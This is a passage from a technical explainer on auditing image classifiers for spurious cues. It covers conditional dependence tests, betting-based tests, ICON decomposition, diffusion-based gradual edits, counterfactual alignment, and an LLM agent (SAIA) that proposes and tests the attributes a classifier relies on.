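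Shuffling the feature only among images with the same true label avoids the problem. Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) did this for a conditional version of HSIC in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*. They also cite a proof by Shah and Peters that no test of conditional independence can control false positives for every distribution of continuous variables. This is less of an obstacle when the auditor conditions only on a class label with a few possible values, because shuffling within each class then gives a valid p-value if the images are independent. The proof matters more when the auditor also conditions on continuous features such as age.

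### How the use of features changes during training

Penzel and colleagues repeated the tests throughout training to see when a network begins or stops using a feature. Their first network was small and took 100 numbers as input, only two of which contained information about the class. Before training, the tests found that the network used 26 of the 100. During training this fell to three, while accuracy levelled off at about 87%. Accuracy later rose again, and by epoch 45 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) the tests detected only the two useful numbers.

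The starting figure also shows how much the tests can miss. A network with random weights normally responds to every input at least slightly, so the correct answer before training was probably close to 100. The tests found only the inputs whose influence was strong enough to detect in 1,000 examples. "Not used" therefore means that the tests did not detect an effect.

They then trained two networks to distinguish melanomas from moles, using over 33,000 images from the ISIC archive. One network was pretrained on ImageNet, and the other started with random weights. After every training batch, they tested which of the 12 features from the 2021 study each network used. The pretrained network used about 25% of them at the start, and the other used none. After about 200 batches, both used about 60%.

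Both networks learned to use age, sex, skin colour and coloured patches. Both also relied heavily on colour, which had mattered for only six of the 23 sets of scores in the earlier study. But the pretrained network used the border more, while the network with random starting weights learned to use dermoscopic structures. A second run from random weights gave similar results. An auditor therefore can't assume that two networks with the same design and training images use the same features.

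Both networks also used the image number, which the researchers attribute to the number's link with the source of the image. The networks never received the number, but they could have recognised a source from its cameras or lighting, and the number would then be associated with their predictions. Penzel and colleagues state that the test can show that information in a feature reaches the prediction, but not that changing the feature would change the prediction.

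This study replaced two of the earlier tests, but the new ones also disagreed. When a network learned to distinguish handwritten threes from eights, a test based on nearest neighbours indicated that the network used nearly all 20 candidate features throughout training, while the other two tests found fewer. The researchers treated the first result as a failure of that test and relied on the majority. A majority vote can correct an error in one test, but it doesn't help with a correlated feature that nobody recorded, because such a feature affects all three tests.

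### Conditioning on other features

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test features without using true labels. Their method gives each image a score for a concept such as "stick" by comparing the image's embedding with that of the word. Nobody has to annotate the images. They then test three hypotheses about the classifier's output for a class:

- *Global independence*: the output is independent of the concept across all images.
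- *Global conditional independence*: the output is independent of the concept once the other concepts are known. For example, "stick" may tell us nothing more about the score for "dog" if we already know about "tail" and "paws".
- *Local conditional independence*: for one particular image, adding the concept's observed value to a set of known concepts does not change the distribution of the output.

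The tests work like a series of bets. To test global independence, the method takes two images and swaps their concept scores. If the concept and the output are independent, the real pairs and the swapped pairs follow the same distribution, and nobody could make money on average by betting on which is which. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and after each bet it becomes

K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + v_t κ_t),

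where v_t is the stake as a fraction of current wealth and κ_t is the payoff, between −1 and 1. The test rejects independence when wealth reaches 20, which corresponds to a significance level of 0.05. If the concept and the output really are independent, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) sets out the general idea that a large gain from betting against a hypothesis is evidence against it.

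An auditor can therefore check the result after every bet and stop as soon as there is enough evidence. Repeatedly checking a chi-square test would produce too many false positives, because each extra check gives the p-value another chance to fall below 0.05. Early stopping would be useful for SEFA, where annotation is slow. The auditor can also rank concepts by the number of bets needed, since stronger associations usually reach the threshold sooner. To control the false discovery rate with 20 concepts, the first rejection requires a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third about 133.

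Teneggi and Sulam tried the method on eight models that connect images and text. For photographs of animals, they tested ten attributes that each species has and ten that it lacks, then counted how many of the ten top-ranked attributes the species has. The F1 score was 0.65 for the global test and 0.57 for the conditional one. Choosing ten attributes at random would give 0.5 on average, so the conditional ranking was only slightly better than chance by this measure. The measure is questionable, because a model may not use every attribute that an animal has. On bird photographs, where the local test used human annotations instead of the models' concept scores, the F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.93.

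The conditional test does not solve the problem of the two equally accurate classifiers, because it conditions on the other recorded concepts and not on the true label. If those concepts do not fully identify the class, the cue can still help predict the class, and therefore the output of a classifier that ignores the cue. The test can also miss a cue that the classifier uses. If "water" and "blue" nearly always occur together, neither adds much information once we know the other, and the test may detect neither.

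*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) conditions on both the other concepts and the true outcome. It divides the variance of a network layer's activations into shares for each concept, the outcome and the unexplained remainder. When several variables could explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes most strongly.

Tests of ICON used skin-lesion images with an artificial microscope lens added to some of the melanomas. The first test audited a network trained on images without the lens, using nine sets of images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. On all nine sets, ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. A linear probe, which measures only whether the concept can be predicted from the activations, gave it up to 12%. Across ten networks trained with the lens on 0 to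 90% of the melanomas, the share of importance ICON gave the lens in the final output rose from about 0 to 43%.

They then added a timestamp to images with the lens and audited a network that had learned to use the lens but had never seen a timestamp. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%, even when its correlation with the lens reached 0.95. This test addresses the problem of correlated features, which the skin-lesion studies could not rule out. But ICON could separate the timestamp from the lens only because the lens was also on its list of concepts. A large unexplained share can be a sign that a concept is missing, though it could also come from real signs of disease or from relationships that a linear method can't represent. Assigning shared variance to the strongest contributor could also hide a weaker cue that the network uses.

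ICON's advantage is mainly in the internal layers. In simulated images where the researchers knew the correct shares, its error in the layer before the output was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. At the output, an ordinary regression method did slightly better, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.15 for ICON. An auditor who has only the classifier's scores may therefore lose little by using partial correlation or regression.

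Statisticians are also working on more reliable tests for audits that condition on many features. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, propose a test that works with any pretrained model and does not require setting aside part of the data. *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (2026) describes a correction for tests that produce too many false positives in practice. A stronger correction is likely to make the test miss more real associations.

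## Changing the cue to confirm that the classifier uses it

A conditional dependence test compares different images with the same true label, which may differ in camera or lighting as well as in the cue. An *intervention* compares an image with an edited copy. If the edit changes only the cue, everything that usually accompanies the cue stays the same. A trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same pixels, so any difference between its outputs for the two images must come from the edit.

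In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) explain the difference using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. The lowest level, association, concerns patterns in data collected by observation alone. The next, intervention, concerns what happens when someone sets a variable to a chosen value, written do(X = x). The highest, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. According to a theorem about this hierarchy, data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher one. To support a claim that the classifier relies on a cue, an association test therefore needs extra assumptions, such as that no unrecorded feature accompanies the cue.

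### Repainting the date stamp

An auditor could test the classifier that Soilis trained on white and yellow stamps by taking 100 images of women, repainting the white stamps yellow and counting how many predicted labels change to "man". A single change shows that the colour affected that prediction, and the count estimates how often this happens. If none of 100 randomly chosen images changes, the true share is probably below 3%. The auditor should also compare the scores, because a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 would leave the label unchanged.

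Testing the original photographs without stamps would help show whether the classifier relies on yellow, white or both. Another control is to paint a yellow bar of the same size elsewhere in the image. If this also changes the label, the classifier may respond to yellow anywhere, not only to a yellow date.

Some cues require more than one edit. In the collection that combined colour and time, a classifier that follows the stamps perfectly would respond to edits of a woman's image as follows:

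| Stamp | Predicted label |
|---|---|
| White date (original) | woman |
| Yellow date | man |
| White date and time | man |
| Yellow date and time | woman |

Yellow has no overall association with either label in this collection, yet repainting the stamp changes the label of every image. An average can hide this. The *causal concept effect*, which Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the difference between two average outputs:

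CaCE = E[F(I) | do(X = 1)] − E[F(I) | do(X = 0)],

where F(I) is the classifier's output for image I, and X is 1 if the feature is present. Suppose F is 1 for "woman" and 0 for "man". If the auditor makes every stamp yellow, half the images get the label "woman", and the same is true if every stamp is white. The effect is 0 because the changes in opposite directions cancel. The auditor should therefore count the changes in individual images before averaging.

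### Changing a property by degrees

Penzel and Denzler change a property gradually and track the classifier's output. They use an image editor that follows written instructions, such as "change the fur color to black". The editor is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step it combines two estimates of the noise:

ē = e(∅) + s × [e(c) − e(∅)].

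Here e(c) is the estimate with the instruction, e(∅) is the estimate without it, and s controls how strongly the editor follows the instruction. The researchers raised s from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, producing 92 versions of a dog photograph with progressively darker fur.

They summarise the classifier's response with the *expected property gradient magnitude*:

E[|∇F|] = (1/n) Σ |∇F(I_x)|,

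where I_x is the version with property value x, and n is the number of versions. They estimate each gradient from the outputs for neighbouring versions. Away from the ends of the sequence, this is typically half the difference between the outputs for the previous and next versions. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step.

With only two versions, the score is |F(I₁) − F(I₀)|, the size of the change in the classifier's output for a single image. More versions can reveal an effect that reverses direction as the cue changes. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a young person whose brown hair turns grey and then white. A classifier might predict an older age for grey hair but a younger one for white hair, because some young people bleach theirs. Comparing only brown with white could miss this effect.

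A high score can also come from noise, so they use a permutation test. They shuffle the outputs among the versions 10,000 times, recalculate the score each time, and use a significance level of 0.01. If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 92 versions, the score is about 0.011. Shuffling separates similar outputs, which typically raises the score to about 0.17. An output that jumps back and forth can score higher before shuffling than after, so the test checks for both unusually low and unusually high scores.

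This test can show that the output follows the order of the edits, but not that the effect is large, because even a tiny drift can be statistically significant if it is smooth.

### Fur colour in cats and dogs

To check the method, Penzel and Denzler trained three classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs. They trained one on the full range of fur colours, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. The two biased classifiers were right more than 92% of the time on images with the same bias, but less than 49% of the time when the colours were reversed.

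The researchers then edited the photograph of a light-furred dog, changing either the fur or the brightness of the background:

| Training images | Score for fur | Did the label change with fur? | Score for background |
|---|---|---|---|
| All colours | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 |

All six effects were statistically significant, although no label changed with the background. The scores for fur also barely differ between the unbiased classifier and the biased ones. Over 92 versions, a score of 0.0099 means the output moved by about 0.9 in total. But the unbiased classifier's output for "cat" never passed 0.5, so it must have gone both up and down. An auditor should plot the outputs and check for changed labels instead of relying on the score alone.

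The difference was clearer when the researchers averaged the outputs for ten images. For dark cats with progressively lighter fur, the score was 0.0064 for the unbiased classifier and 0.0121 and 0.0108 for the two biased ones. Only the biased classifiers changed their predictions on average.

Penzel and Denzler also ran three conditional dependence tests on these classifiers. By majority vote, the tests indicated that all three classifiers used fur colour and that the two biased ones also used background brightness. In the edited images, however, the background had little effect on either biased classifier. This may be because the tests measured brightness from the four corner pixels. If photographs with dark corners also tend to show darker fur, the background would be associated with the output even if the classifiers used only the fur. Another possibility is that the background matters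 in images the researchers did not edit.

The same edit can have very different effects in two images. In another experiment, Penzel and Denzler trained eight kinds of network to tell whether a person was young, and turned one young person's hair grey in a photograph. They tested each network before training and after each of 100 rounds. A DenseNet121 that started with ImageNet weights changed its prediction in 86 of these 101 tests. When they edited a photograph of another young person, who wore visible make-up, the networks' outputs hardly changed. An auditor therefore needs to edit a random sample of images to make a general claim about a classifier.

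### Coloured patches on melanomas

The conditional tests on skin-lesion classifiers could not separate the coloured patches from other features of the same images. Penzel and Denzler addressed this problem in new classifiers by adding the patches to other images.

The researchers trained four kinds of network to distinguish melanomas from nevi (moles). They trained a biased and an unbiased version of each, starting from ImageNet weights. Half the nevi in the biased training data had coloured patches beside them, while the unbiased data had no patches. The researchers then chose ten melanoma images that the biased and unbiased networks had classified correctly. They gradually blended five different patches into each image, using patches from images outside the training and test data.

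The table gives the average scores. The final column is the difference in a biased network's accuracy between test data with and without patches.

| Network | Unbiased training | Biased training | ImageNet weights only | Accuracy lost without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 | 0.00062 | 6.3 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 | 0.00066 | 6.3 points |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 | 0.00081 | 8.3 points |
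| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 | 0.00129 | 4.0 points |

For every network, the score was at least eight times as high after biased training as after unbiased training. The skin, the camera and the lesion stayed the same within each sequence, so they can't explain the response. The unbiased networks control for the edit itself. If the networks had reacted only because a blended patch looks unnatural or covers part of the image, the unbiased ones should have reacted strongly too.

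On average, the three biased convolutional networks changed their predictions from melanoma to nevus. The vision transformer, ViT-B/16, did not, and it also had the lowest score and lost the least accuracy. Penzel and Denzler take this as a sign that convolutional networks learn the patches more strongly, but they tested only one transformer.

Networks with only ImageNet weights were more sensitive to patches than those trained on unbiased lesion data, although the difference was negligible for ResNet18. The researchers suggest that large blocks of colour help networks recognise everyday objects, and that training on lesions teaches a network to ignore them. A network can therefore be sensitive to a cue even if its latest training data is unbiased. An auditor can also test the starting network to measure how much sensitivity the new training added.

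### An agent that proposes and tests cues

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automated the choice of edits. Their agent, SAIA, is a language model that can write and run code, generate and edit images, and obtain the classifier's scores. It works in a loop:

1. The agent can retrieve the ImageNet images with the highest scores for a class, such as "vase", and look for what they have in common.
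2. It proposes attributes that might raise the score, then generates or edits images to test them.
3. It states a conclusion, such as that the classifier prefers vases with flowers.
4. Another instance of the language model describes ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. An image generator produces them, and the classifier scores them.
5. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent revises its hypothesis and starts again.

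In one run, the agent first concluded that a classifier gave teddy bears higher scores in educational settings. But scores on the generated images were high when a child was playing with the bear, so the agent pursued that explanation instead. Li and colleagues allow up to ten rounds, which cost about $3 in total, but most runs ended after two to four.

SAIA was tested on 130 artificial classifiers built to rely on known cues. The cues were of 18 kinds, such as colour, material, setting, or the age or gender of a person in the image. Each classifier combined an object detector with an attribute detector. For example, a bird classifier that relied on beaches gave a bird its full score on a beach and a lower score elsewhere.

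SAIA's descriptions became better at predicting the classifiers' scores over successive rounds, and approached the level of the true descriptions. Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which of two descriptions was closer to the true one. When a classifier relied strongly on the cue, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over those from three simpler methods in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest advantage over the 50% expected by chance.

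Ten more classifiers relied on two attributes each. Five needed both, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and SAIA identified both attributes in four of them. In the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA identified both in only one. A version of the agent that did not check its conclusions found both attributes in none of the ten. SAIA may miss alternatives because it can stop after finding one attribute that explains high scores. An auditor with a table of semantic features could test each alternative separately.

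Li and colleagues then used SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, which detects objects in street scenes. They checked its conclusions on real photographs with and without the attribute:

| Classifier and class | Attribute | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
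| YOLOv8, pedestrian | crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, biker | angled or rear view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

The differences are all in the same direction in real images, but these comparisons are not strict interventions. Pedestrians on crosswalks may also be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars. Painting out the crosswalk under the same pedestrian would be a better test. SAIA can make such edits, but its final check compares two separate groups of images.

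### Letting the classifier choose the edit

Two years earlier, *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) had used a method that did not require choosing a cue beforehand. The method alters an image until one classifier's score falls, then feeds the altered image to other classifiers to see whether their scores change too.

The method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers z and reconstructs it as D(z). For a classifier f, the researchers compute

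z_λ = z − λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z,

which moves z in the direction that lowers the score. They increase λ until the score has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise. The reconstruction D(z_λ) is the counterfactual image. For another classifier g, they then calculate

relative change = [g(D(z_λ)) − g(D(z))] / [f(D(z_λ)) − f(D(z))].

If the score of f falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the score of g falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the relative change is 0.5. A value near 0 means the edit hardly changes the score of g, and a negative value means the two scores move in opposite directions.

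Cohen and colleagues tested this on classifiers for facial attributes, using 400 images per attribute. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in both the training labels and the predictions, but their relative change was low, meaning that the edit that changed one prediction had little effect on the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were weakly correlated in the data but had a high relative change. A correlation in the training data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two classifiers to use the same features.

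They also planted a bias by adding 0.3 times the output of an "arched eyebrows" classifier to that of a "smiling" classifier. In their example image, the relative change between "smiling" and "arched eyebrows" rose from 0.01 to 0.97.

For Waterbirds, edits for "waterbird" also changed the score of a classifier for water backgrounds. The relative change fell from 0.35 with ordinary training to 0.25 with GroupDRO, which focuses on the worst-performing group. The AUC on images without the usual pairing of bird and background rose from 0.69 to 0.92.

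A relative change does not show which feature the classifiers share. Smiling changes the shape of the nose, so classifiers for smiling and pointy noses might both respond to that shape. In another example from Cohen and colleagues, classifiers for cows and chickens both give lower scores when an image contains a beach. Their scores would move together, although neither animal is a cue for the other. The method can also miss a cue that the autoencoder can't reproduce. For example, if the autoencoder leaves out a small hospital tag, no counterfactual image can show the tag changing.

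### Edits that change more than the cue

An edit supports a claim about the cue only if it changes nothing else in the image. When Penzel and Denzler told the editing model to change the background colour and keep the fur unchanged, it sometimes changed the animal more than the background. In another failure, it replaced the animal with a different one. The researchers suspect that such background edits were uncommon in the model's training images.

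They therefore changed the background with a formula that brightened or darkened pixels near the edges. This could still alter an animal that was off centre or filled the frame, and the unbiased classifier labelled some of the edited dogs "cat". For grey hair, they had to limit the edit's strength because stronger edits produced artifacts. They conclude that a person still needs to inspect the edited images.

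An auditor can automate part of this inspection. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a detector and a segmentation model to outline the region that should change. It then aligns the original and edited images to correct for small shifts, and checks that enough has changed inside the outline and little outside it. This check would catch a new background but not an unwanted change inside the outline, such as a different muzzle on a dog when only its fur should have been recoloured.

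Generated images can themselves be biased. Li and colleagues found that their generator almost always produced a man for "a person wearing a tie". An agent that used these images to study a tie classifier could hardly separate the effect of ties from the effect of men. When the researchers deliberately biased the generator towards men or women, SAIA still found that the classifier relied on men, but it needed more rounds when the bias was towards men. In another test, they replaced half of the agent's prompts with blank ones, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials.

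Edits that follow a classifier's gradient can also produce *adversarial examples*, where a barely visible pattern of noise changes the label. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that such a change does not show which concepts the classifier uses. A very small edit is therefore not necessarily a good one. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about many small changes spread over an image, and favors clearly changing a single factor. It also discards label changes that an independently trained classifier does not reproduce. This helps remove noise that affects only one network, but could also discard a real cue that the other network did not learn.

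Using real photographs avoids unnatural edits. *Spurious Features Everywhere* searched for photographs that showed a suspected cue without the class it accompanied. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird" when no hummingbird was present, including some with bees on the feeder. This is strong evidence that something in these scenes can lead the classifiers to predict "hummingbird" without the bird. An auditor would still need to remove the feeder from the same photograph to establish that the feeder is responsible.

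### Using the ranked list to choose edits

An auditor can't deliberately edit a cue that nobody has named. Penzel and Denzler acknowledge that their method needs a specific property to test, and suggest combining it with methods that search for properties. The ranked list from SEFA or SECA can provide these. For Soilis's colour collection, an auditor could turn the following entries into edits:

| Entry | V | Edit |
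|---|---|---|
| yellow-year | 0.96 | repaint yellow stamps white |
| shirt | 0.62 | recolour the shirt and leave the stamp alone |
| year | 0.36 | remove the year and keep the day and month in the same colour |

If the classifier uses only the stamp's colour, repainting the stamp will change nearly every label, while editing the shirt or the year will change few or none. The auditor could then discard "shirt" and "year" as side effects of the saliency maps and annotations.

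The list also reduces the number of images to edit. Making 100 edits for each of the 1,265 columns in the pedestrian table would require 126,500 edited images, compared with 2,000 for a shortlist of 20 features. The auditor can shorten the list further by testing which associations remain among images with the same true label. This test works only if the cue varies within each class, and the stamps in the colour collection do not vary that way.

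The shortlist should also include rare features with high lift, such as a hospital tag that appears in only a few X-rays, all labeled "pneumonia", because the effect of an edit does not depend on how common the cue is. The auditor could paste the tag into 100 X-rays that the classifier labels "healthy". If the classifier always relies on the tag to choose a label, all 100 labels will change.

A cue that the maps and annotators missed will not be on the list. An auditor can look for such cues without naming them by covering one small area of an image at a time and recording how the score changes. Penzel and Denzler tried this on the dog photograph with grey squares nine pixels wide. Covering the head changed the score most, but this did not show whether the classifier was using the shape of the head, the ears or the colour of the fur.
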